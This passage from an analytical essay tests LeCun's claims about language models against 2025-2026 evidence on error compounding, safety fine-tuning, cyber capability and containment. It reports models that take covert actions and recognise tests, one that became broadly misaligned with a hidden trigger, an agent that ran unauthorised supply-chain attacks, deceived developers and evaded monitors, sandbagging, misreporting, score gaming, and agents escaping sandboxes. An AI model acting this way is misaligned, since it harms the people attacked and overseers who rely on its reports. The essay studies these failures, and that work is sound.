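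On the other side, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* derives exponential decay by assuming that every step carries at least some fixed risk of an unacceptable error and that later tokens cannot undo one. Critics of LeCun reject both assumptions, so the proof will not persuade them. The paper's result about checking is more useful. If a perfect checker periodically inspects the text and repairs any errors, earlier errors stop making later ones more likely. The paper argues that this works well for code, where a checker can find most faults close to where they occur, and poorly for a poem, whose quality depends on lines the model has not yet written.

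Real checkers are imperfect, and a model's own doubt is a weak one because it misses errors the model makes confidently. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, trained two small models to write in segments, measure how uncertain they were about each segment, and erase and rewrite the doubtful ones. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the smaller model averaged 43%, against 38% with the best rival training method. The larger one averaged 45%, against 41%. The gains are decent, but the title oversells them. Given 32 attempts at each problem, the smaller model solved 77% of the problems at least once, compared with 83% when trained with one of the rival methods.

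Agents get better checks from their surroundings. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4 with those of a later model and found that the older model tended to repeat actions that had not worked, while the later one adapted much better after a mistake. Agents still struggled in settings without clear feedback. Such feedback probably explains much of the progress in programming, where an agent can run a test suite and see at once that something is broken, whereas a business plan provides no such signal until the business fails.

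LeCun was therefore wrong to conclude that autoregressive language models are "doomed". Long tasks are harder for them than short ones, often in the way he described, and their own mistakes make further mistakes more likely. But more capable models, written reasoning and outside checks have all lowered the failure rate, and none required giving up autoregression.

### Errors of fact

Invented facts are a separate problem because they have little to do with the length of the answer. A model may name the wrong year for a battle in the first token of a very short answer, and voting won't correct the error if the model never learned the date.

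Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that such inventions, which researchers call hallucinations, are an ordinary result of how developers train and test models. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from a pattern, so a model that saw the date once in training, or never, can only guess or decline to answer. Most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a model with a 20% chance of guessing right earns 0.2 on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Declining would be the better choice if the test deducted more than a quarter of a point for a wrong answer.

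On this account, the fault lies in what training rewards, as it did in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle, and an autoregressive model can learn to say that it doesn't know. A model that declined every question would never invent anything, but it would be useless. Developers have to choose how many good answers to give up to avoid a bad one, and a model can make that trade well only if it can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

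Giving the model the missing information is often better than having it decline. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* distinguishes uncertainty that more information could remove from uncertainty that comes from the task itself. Most factual questions involve the first kind, so a model that can search a database could in principle reach 100% accuracy on them. The published scores compared in the paper are consistent with this. On tests of simple facts, the best models score highly and the leading scores are still spread out, which suggests there is room to improve. On tests with ambiguous questions, scores have levelled off well below the maximum, perhaps because the questions have no single right answer.

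LeCun's February 2023 claim that human feedback can mitigate invented facts but not fix them has held up better than his formula. Even with a search tool, a model can get the wrong document or misread the right one. A lawyer who uses a language model to find precedents still has to look up every case it cites, because invented cases look like real ones.

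## 2025 and 2026: what fine-tuning does and does not achieve for safety

LeCun's best argument for calling language models uncontrollable is that fine-tuning never covers the long tail of prompts. By 2025 researchers were testing that argument directly by training models against a particular kind of bad behaviour, then looking for it in situations the training had left out.

### Rare failures and impossible ones

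Suppose a model does something it shouldn't with probability q each time someone runs it, and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one failure in N runs is

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

This is LeCun's formula turned around, with whole runs in place of tokens.

| Failure rate per run, q | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 75% | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
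| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | practically 100% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |

If a model fails 0.1% of the time, someone who runs it ten times will probably never see a failure, but a company that runs it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one. That rate is a nuisance if the failure is a rude answer, but would be intolerable if it were an attack on a hospital's computers.

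The number of test runs limits how low a failure rate testing can establish. If N independent runs produce no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N (at 95% confidence), so 1,000 clean runs leave room for a rate of 0.3%. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million runs takes about three million clean runs. LeCun compares making AI safe to making airliners safe, and aviation regulators want any catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers calculate that figure from the failure rates of the parts and how many would have to fail together, rather than flying billions of test hours. They can't do the same for a language model, because the limits on its behavior are spread across billions of parameters that nobody can test one by one.

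A single q also hides differences between inputs. Let q(x) be the chance of failure on input x, and p(x) the share of use that x makes up. The average failure rate is Σ p(x) × q(x), while the worst case is the largest q(x) for any input that might come up. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of long tasks with tools but never in ordinary conversation. If those tasks make up 1% of its use, the average is 0.02%. If they grow to 30%, the average rises to 0.6%, though the model hasn't changed. Someone who wants the model to misbehave will look for the inputs where q(x) is highest. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that by December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, although the time its testers needed had risen from minutes to several hours.

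LeCun's argument best fits a worst-case sense of "controllable", which covers inputs that the developers did not foresee. He is right in the strictest sense, because fine-tuning cannot make a forbidden text impossible unless developers also block some tokens outright. A language model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with the formula exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), which is always above zero. But a probability of 10⁻³⁰ is low enough for any engineering purpose, so the practical questions are how low training can push the rate of forbidden text and whether the rate stays low when the input is unfamiliar.

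### Training against covert behaviour

The best-known attempt to measure this is a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception. The researchers trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, against covert actions, defined as hiding or distorting information that matters to the task. The models learned to consult and reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting. On 26 evaluations unlike the training situations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

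A thirtyfold drop in the failure rate in unfamiliar situations is strong evidence against a simple version of LeCun's argument, in which fine-tuning helps only on prompts much like the training examples. But at a failure rate of 0.4%, at least one failure in 1,000 runs is still nearly certain, as the table shows.

The 0.4% may also understate how often the models would misbehave in real use. The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and did so more after the training. A model acted covertly less often when the researchers made it more aware of being tested, and more often when they made it less aware. They therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from recognising tests. If a model recognised 80% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, but misbehaved in 2% of the rest, its measured rate would be 0.4%. Its rate in real use, where there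 are no tests to recognise, would be 2%.

### Ten faults and an automated researcher

Fine-tuning also worked on a wider range of faults in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026), where AI agents developed the training methods. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score based on several tests of one fault, and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The ten faults included deception, reward hacking, invented claims and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, so an agent could not succeed by making the model useless.

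For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the improvement did not carry over when an agent trained against only one test. This suggests that LeCun's long tail is real but that varied training examples can shorten it.

The improvements were partial. In two runs on sycophancy that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its safety training. Training on about 2,400 examples brought it to 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The audit uses scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these scores are a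 poor guide to how often an ordinary user would see it.

An agent can train a model only against faults that somebody knows how to test for. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare faults have no tests, and that some may appear only during days of autonomous work, which makes each trial slow and expensive. They did not check whether the gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, a common way to make agents more capable.

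### Narrow training with wide effects

Fine-tuning can also change much more of a model's behavior than its developers intended. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were alarming, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

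The insecure code alone did not cause this, because training on the same code had hardly any such effect when the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. Presumably the model had learned something about the kind of assistant that would quietly sabotage a user. In another version of the experiment, the model gave the alarming answers only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

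The damage seems easy to repair once someone has noticed it. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in June 2025 that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore such a model. But developers can't fully predict how fine-tuning will generalise. The same tendency to generalise probably explains both why training on bad code led to bad values and why training against covert actions worked in situations it hadn't covered.

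### GPT-6 Astra and the model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's new flagship. The test placed models in a simulated computer network and checked whether they carried out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked the models for such attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of their task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects.

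AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that would normally block this activity. The 29.2% therefore comes closer to showing what training alone achieved, which makes it useful for testing LeCun's claim, but it does not estimate what customers would see. AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have detected the simulation. This could bias the result either way, since a model might behave better if it detects signs of being watched, or worse if it detects that its targets are not real.

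AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack outside that scope. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked, so Astra's requests for permission are progress, but it did not reliably wait for a real answer.

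OpenAI's own test suggested the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results can be correct because they come from different tests, but 0% on one test and 29.2% on another don't much help a user decide whether to trust Astra on a third kind of task.

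On 28 September, the day AISI published its test, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to exceed its authority without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

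OpenAI followed the process that LeCun recommends when it tested a prototype, found a fault and decided not to release the model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November. The episode also shows that control can get worse from one version to the next, even at a company that has just advertised an improvement in it.

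### Arvan's argument that nobody can verify alignment

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that no amount of testing could settle whether a model is safe. A model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell the truth only until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and lie after that. Everything it does before that moment fits both rules equally well. For any finite set of tests, infinitely many rules fit the results but lead to different behaviour later. Examining the model's insides doesn't help, he argues, because researchers can study it under only a tiny share of the conditions it might meet. He concludes that society can keep AI in line only the way it does people, through police, military and social practices.

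Arvan's argument supports LeCun's first claim, but it would count just as strongly against his second. The world model in LeCun's proposed design also learns from finite data, and it could also predict well in every test and then badly when it matters. If Arvan is right, redesigning AI won't make it verifiably safe either.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a similar problem in the 1950s. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds to turn out blue next year. Two rules can fit the evidence equally well without being equally likely. A cashier who has been honest for 20 years might follow the rule "be honest until next Tuesday", but her employer is right to trust her. Arvan's remedy needs the same kind of trust, because police and social pressure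 work only if past reactions to them are a guide to future ones. His proof shows that tests can't give certainty, but it doesn't show that they are uninformative.

Training also makes some rules much more likely than others, and nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for changing its behaviour on an arbitrary date. Most of Arvan's infinitely many rules are unlikely for this reason, but the rule of behaving well whenever a situation looks like a test is an exception. Training can reward that rule, because developers can penalise only the misbehaviour they catch. A model that followed it would be like Bengio's driver, who slows down at the speed detectors. Arvan is also right that nobody has safely tested how a model behaves when it really has power over people. His general proof is too strong, but the evidence from tests is weak in these two cases.

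### Does control keep up with capability?

Some evidence suggests that more capable models are easier to control. OpenAI reported in 2025 that when Anthropic tested OpenAI's models across a range of safety scenarios, the reasoning models generally did best. This makes sense because a model has to understand a rule before it can follow it. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo Research found a much lower rate of data falsification in Astra than in Sol.

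But a model that wants for skill can be harmless however badly it behaves. For an attack, the two factors multiply:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

If Sol and Astra had both attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Sol had succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, their completion rates would have been 6.3% and 29.1%, almost exactly what AISI found. A difference in skill alone could therefore produce that result. But AISI also saw more unsanctioned activity of various kinds from Astra, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Skill did grow quickly, though. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that on a later AISI test, a hardened simulation of a company network, Sol failed every time and Astra succeeded in every completed run. If a model's success rate quadruples, its developers have to cut its attempts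 by three quarters to keep the number of completed attacks the same.

By that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra did not improve enough. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. He argues that similar scores mean alignment is falling behind, because he expects the problem to get harder and the tests to become more misleading.

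The tests are becoming harder to trust. The newsletter Transformer noted that GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raised the concern that it was behaving well only to pass. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, which had been one of the main ways to check what a model was doing.

Handing the research to AI, as Chen and colleagues did, may make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could produce a convincing case for a model's safety that contains undetected errors, even if the AI doing the research isn't trying to deceive anyone. This risk is smaller for faults with a clear test, which is why Chen and colleagues chose them. On the evidence so far, training keeps lowering the rate of faults that developers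 can measure, but the rate elsewhere is getting harder to know.

### Token by token, or the wrong goals?

LeCun blames the way language models work, above all that they write one token at a time without planning. The failures of 2026 look more like the result of what training rewarded.

A supply-chain attack takes many coordinated steps. If bad behaviour came from an accumulation of wrong tokens, it would mostly look like confusion, and a model would seldom complete a long attack. Astra completed one in more than a quarter of runs. After one of the year's real incidents, AISI said the behaviour arose because the agent persistently pursued its assigned objective, according to IT Brief UK.

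Persistence was an issue with GPT-6.1 as well. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less prone to "laziness", or slacking off when a task gets hard, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks learns to get past obstacles, which can include missing permissions.

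Even the agents that Chen and colleagues used to work on other models' faults cheated. Monitors detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, an agent had run the same model again in the hope of getting a better score by chance. One agent justified this by calling the process "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

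Emergent misalignment is evidence of the same kind. Betley and colleagues trained models with the same architecture on the same insecure code, but varied the reason the user gave for wanting it. The resulting models behaved very differently, although all of them generated text one token at a time.

A machine of LeCun's design could fail in similar ways. If its task was to get into a target system and its guardrails didn't mention other people's software, the plan that scored best might go through that software. His design has an advantage when a limit is easy to write down. A guardrail could list the permitted network addresses, and the machine would check every plan against the list. Astra was given its limits as instructions and sometimes broke them. But a programmer can put the same check between a language model and the network without changing how the model writes. Nobody knows how to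 write a limit like "don't deceive the reviewer" as a list, and either kind of machine would probably have to learn it from examples.

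## November 2025 to September 2026: whether the models are still too weak

From late 2025, the evidence on LeCun's claim that language models are too weak to be dangerous began to differ by the kind of danger. A model that helps a beginner only a little in a laboratory can still be very good at breaking into computers.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. They lied to Claude about the purpose of the work, which got them past its safety training for long enough to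 start the operation.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, and decided which data to take. In one stage, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, which is the fault LeCun complains about. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, for example, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But it is a smaller obstacle in hacking than in legal work, because a hacker who tries a false password finds out at once that it doesn't work.

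The hackers relied mostly on freely available security tools, so Claude didn't have to invent anything. It carried out a strategy that people had devised, and this was enough to get into real networks. LeCun's argument leaves out this combination of human strategy and AI labour.

After the report, US Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation of AI. LeCun replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. (Regulatory capture is when companies bend rules to their own advantage, here to shut out competitors.) He accused these people of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models banned. He also shared a post by a commentator who had asked Claude whether the report contained any evidence. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar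 accusation against Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

LeCun had some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic sells the model and investigated the case itself, and its report names no victims and lists no technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own records. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* describes criticism from others. Anthropic's interest in the finding is a reason to check it, but LeCun's post is about Anthropic's motives and gives no reason to think that the intrusions didn't happen, or that people did more of the work than Anthropic claimed.

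### A simulated company network

AISI, the British government's testing body, which has no model to sell, built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that ends with full control of the network. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The first model to finish it was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

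In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck. But the newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a second simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

LeCun's error formula fits this sort of task quite well, since each step usually depends on the one before. To complete all 32 steps 30% of the time, a model has to succeed at each step with probability 0.3^(1/32), or 96.3%. To complete them 60% of the time, it needs 98.4%. So cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% doubles the number of complete attacks.

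These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't plan. LeCun may be right that agents can't predict the results of their actions. But an agent inside a computer network can make a lot of progress without good predictions, because it can try something, read the response and try something else. This method would work badly for a robot learning about stairs, because falls would soon damage it.

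The simulation was easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, there were no defenders or defensive tools, and setting off alarms had no consequences. These conditions greatly help an unreliable model, because it can fail and keep trying without consequences. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten such attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one complete attack. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps, the completion rate would fall from 30% to about 6%, and the first failure would alert them to the attacker.

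AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, which is still a serious finding for a hospital that has put off its security updates. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

AISI also estimated in November 2025 that models' 80% time horizons on computer security tasks were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. These figures rest on a small set of tasks, only six of which take an expert eight hours or more. But AISI capped the amount of text that models could process on each task, because without the cap they succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon.

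Growth like this suggests that language models were too weak only for the time being, and not in principle.

### "BS from self-delusion"

LeCun's response to Mythos was short. "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion," he wrote on 9 April, in a post that NewsX reproduces.

LeCun was replying to Aisle, an AI security company. According to TelecomLive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*, Aisle had claimed that smaller, cheaper models could do much of the same work of finding security flaws. If so, Mythos was less special than Anthropic suggested, but the danger would be more widespread. LeCun's post works as an objection to Anthropic's marketing but is a poor reason to think that language models are too weak to do damage.

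Part of the disagreement about Mythos came from confusion between versions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some testers used an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 at computer security, while the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. AISI's scores fit this account.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took a position between Anthropic's alarm and LeCun's dismissal. Its paper *The AI Security Landscape* argues that the skills of Mythos and GPT-5.5 followed a long-standing trend rather than a sudden jump, but that they still pose credible risks to critical infrastructure. Both points can be true, since a steady trend still threatens anyone whose security depended on it stopping.

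### Astra and the "Critical" level

OpenAI sorts its models by how dangerous they could be. A model reaches the Critical level in computer security if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed there.

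OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the reasons. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In separate work with experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

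All of this is OpenAI's assessment of its own product, and it describes the model with access that ordinary customers don't get. OpenAI may also have rated the model too high out of caution, since a rating that is too low could do more harm. LeCun would no doubt add that calling a product dangerously powerful is a way of advertising it. But the rating also hurt OpenAI, because it delayed parts of Astra's development and release and restricted access to its most advanced security skills. AISI later tested Astra in a hardened simulation, where it succeeded in every completed run. That result is consistent with OpenAI's findings, though even a hardened simulation differs from a real company whose staff are watching for intrusions.

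OpenAI bases its case for releasing Astra on refusals, filters and monitoring, not on the model being too weak. When it tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with computer attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The filters around Astra had to deal with the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

### Beginners in a laboratory

The evidence from biology fits LeCun's view better. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a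 harmless virus.

All 153 participants could use the internet, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Of those 77, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had the internet alone. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

The models wrote good step-by-step instructions for some tasks, but they often gave wrong answers about which materials to order and couldn't demonstrate how to hold a pipette. This supports LeCun's view that fluent text is a poor substitute for knowing how the physical world works.

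However, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. Even if 10 of the 77 people with models had succeeded, about double the rate in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The people with models did somewhat better at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. The trial's results make a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025 unlikely, but a small or moderate benefit is still quite possible.

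The trial also provides little evidence about the models of 2026, or about people who already have some skill. Much of the public evidence on both is the AI companies' own judgement. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and "CB-2" capabilities if it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

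In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as past the first threshold but not the second, CB-2, though it called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic reached the same conclusion on both thresholds for Claude Opus 5. In September it judged, "with some uncertainty", that its newest model, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2.

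These judgements are less certain than the labels suggest. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make such weapons, so the CB-1 rating in June was probably in part a precaution. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that most of the case against CB-2 depends on tests with human experts. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, one who is unusually good at getting answers out of a model could change the result.

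Repeating the trial with 2026 models would provide better evidence than any of these ratings. It should include people with a few years of training, because complete beginners fail for so many reasons that better advice may not be enough for them to succeed.

### Spreading knowledge and creating it

In June 2026 LeCun spoke with the journalist Steven Levy at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. The American government had just barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and LeCun compared this with the Catholic Church's resistance to the printing press. He called anyone who blocks language models as too dangerous "a medieval obscurantist", as quoted in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He described language models as a way to spread existing knowledge. Xataka reports that he said they are not, for the moment, a way to generate new knowledge.

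TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes LeCun as saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." He dismissed the gloomier predictions about computer security, saying that email had brought spam and scams and that people then fixed those problems.

The claim about new knowledge has become harder to defend, especially in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, so it is too early to count all 722 as discoveries. But a computer-verified proof of something nobody had proved before is new knowledge, however the model arrived at it.

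LeCun could fairly reply that he had said "for the moment", and that at VivaTech he had already named mathematics and code as the two things language models do very well. He can also still argue that they won't make discoveries in fields where slow experiments are the only way to check an idea. This narrower claim may well be right, but it doesn't cover computer security, which is largely about code. Each previously unknown flaw that Astra found was also a small but dangerous discovery.

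A model can do harm without creating new knowledge. The hackers of 2025 used existing tools, and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers weapons that people already know how to make. The printing press is also a misleading comparison, because a model can carry out an attack as well as describe one.

### Sciences Po, and what counts as too weak

LeCun returned to the subject on 16 September at Sciences Po, a university in Paris. OpenAI had placed Astra at its Critical level fifteen days earlier, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just called for the industry to slow down. Alliancy reports that LeCun judged scenarios in which an AI beyond human intelligence launches cyberattacks everywhere or organises bioterrorism to be unrealistic in the short term. He thought AI would probably surpass people eventually, but not within three years. In Alliancy's summary of his view, only an AI that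 surpasses people could bring about the dangers Amodei described.

He may be right about those scenarios, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not show otherwise. But serious damage requires far less capability than those scenarios do.

The claim that language models are too weak to do serious damage is no longer true in computer security. Even if one doubts Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign and discounts OpenAI's rating of Astra, AISI's results show models carrying out long attacks that none could finish a year before. If such attacks stay rare, it will be because of safeguards, restricted access and defenders. In biology, the claim has been neither proven nor disproven. The best experiment favours LeCun, but it used models that are now more than a year old, and the companies' own ratings have since become less reassuring.

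### Too weak to take control

To wipe out humanity or take power from it, an AI would need much more than skill at breaking into networks. It would have to pursue a goal for months while people tried to stop it, obtain money and computers, survive attempts to switch it off, and act in the physical world. Nobody has shown a language model doing anything close to this. The hardest tasks in AISI's published results from the spring take a person about 20 hours, on networks that nobody is actively defending. In the espionage campaign, people made the main decisions.

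AI could also gain that kind of power by taking over AI research and building stronger successors without people. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below its engineers in June 2026, Opus 5 "not close to substituting" for its research staff in July, and Mythos 5.1 still well below its engineers in September. METR's outside testing agreed with the June assessment. Otherwise, these are also a developer's own judgements, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to find it safe.

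Models show signs of some of the necessary abilities. *Behold Mythos!* quotes Anthropic's concern about a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" in connection with Mythos 5. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to underperform on a test, it did so without its monitors noticing, and that it could sometimes get sabotage past them. The testers had asked for this behaviour, so the result shows that Astra can hide what it is doing, but not that it would do so unasked. Some of OpenAI's agents did break into an outside company, Hugging Face, in July 2026 with no human attacker directing them, though this reflects a failure of containment as much as the agents' abilities.

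LeCun is therefore still right that present language models are too weak to take control, but he has less reason to think that they will stay so. A three-month project is about 520 working hours, or 26 times as long as AISI's 20-hour simulation. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow from 20 hours to 520 in about 22 months, within the three years that LeCun allows. This is an illustration and not a forecast, since AISI measured that rate on short, self-contained tasks, and a longer project differs from a struggle against people who know about it.

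LeCun says language models lack foresight and a grasp of the physical world. An AI would need both, among other abilities, to take control, and AMI Labs is trying to build them into the world models he proposes as a replacement. After the Sciences Po talk, Alliancy remarked that, by LeCun's own reasoning, his world models seem to be the ones to worry about.

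## July to December 2026: agents that left their sandboxes, and the case for better containment

LeCun can grant that language models are unreliable, and even good at breaking into computers, as long as somebody keeps them contained. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and attacked another company. LeCun blamed the sandboxes, but OpenAI and the outside researchers who investigated also found fault with the agents.

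### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In early July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. To see what the agents could do, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, without internet access.

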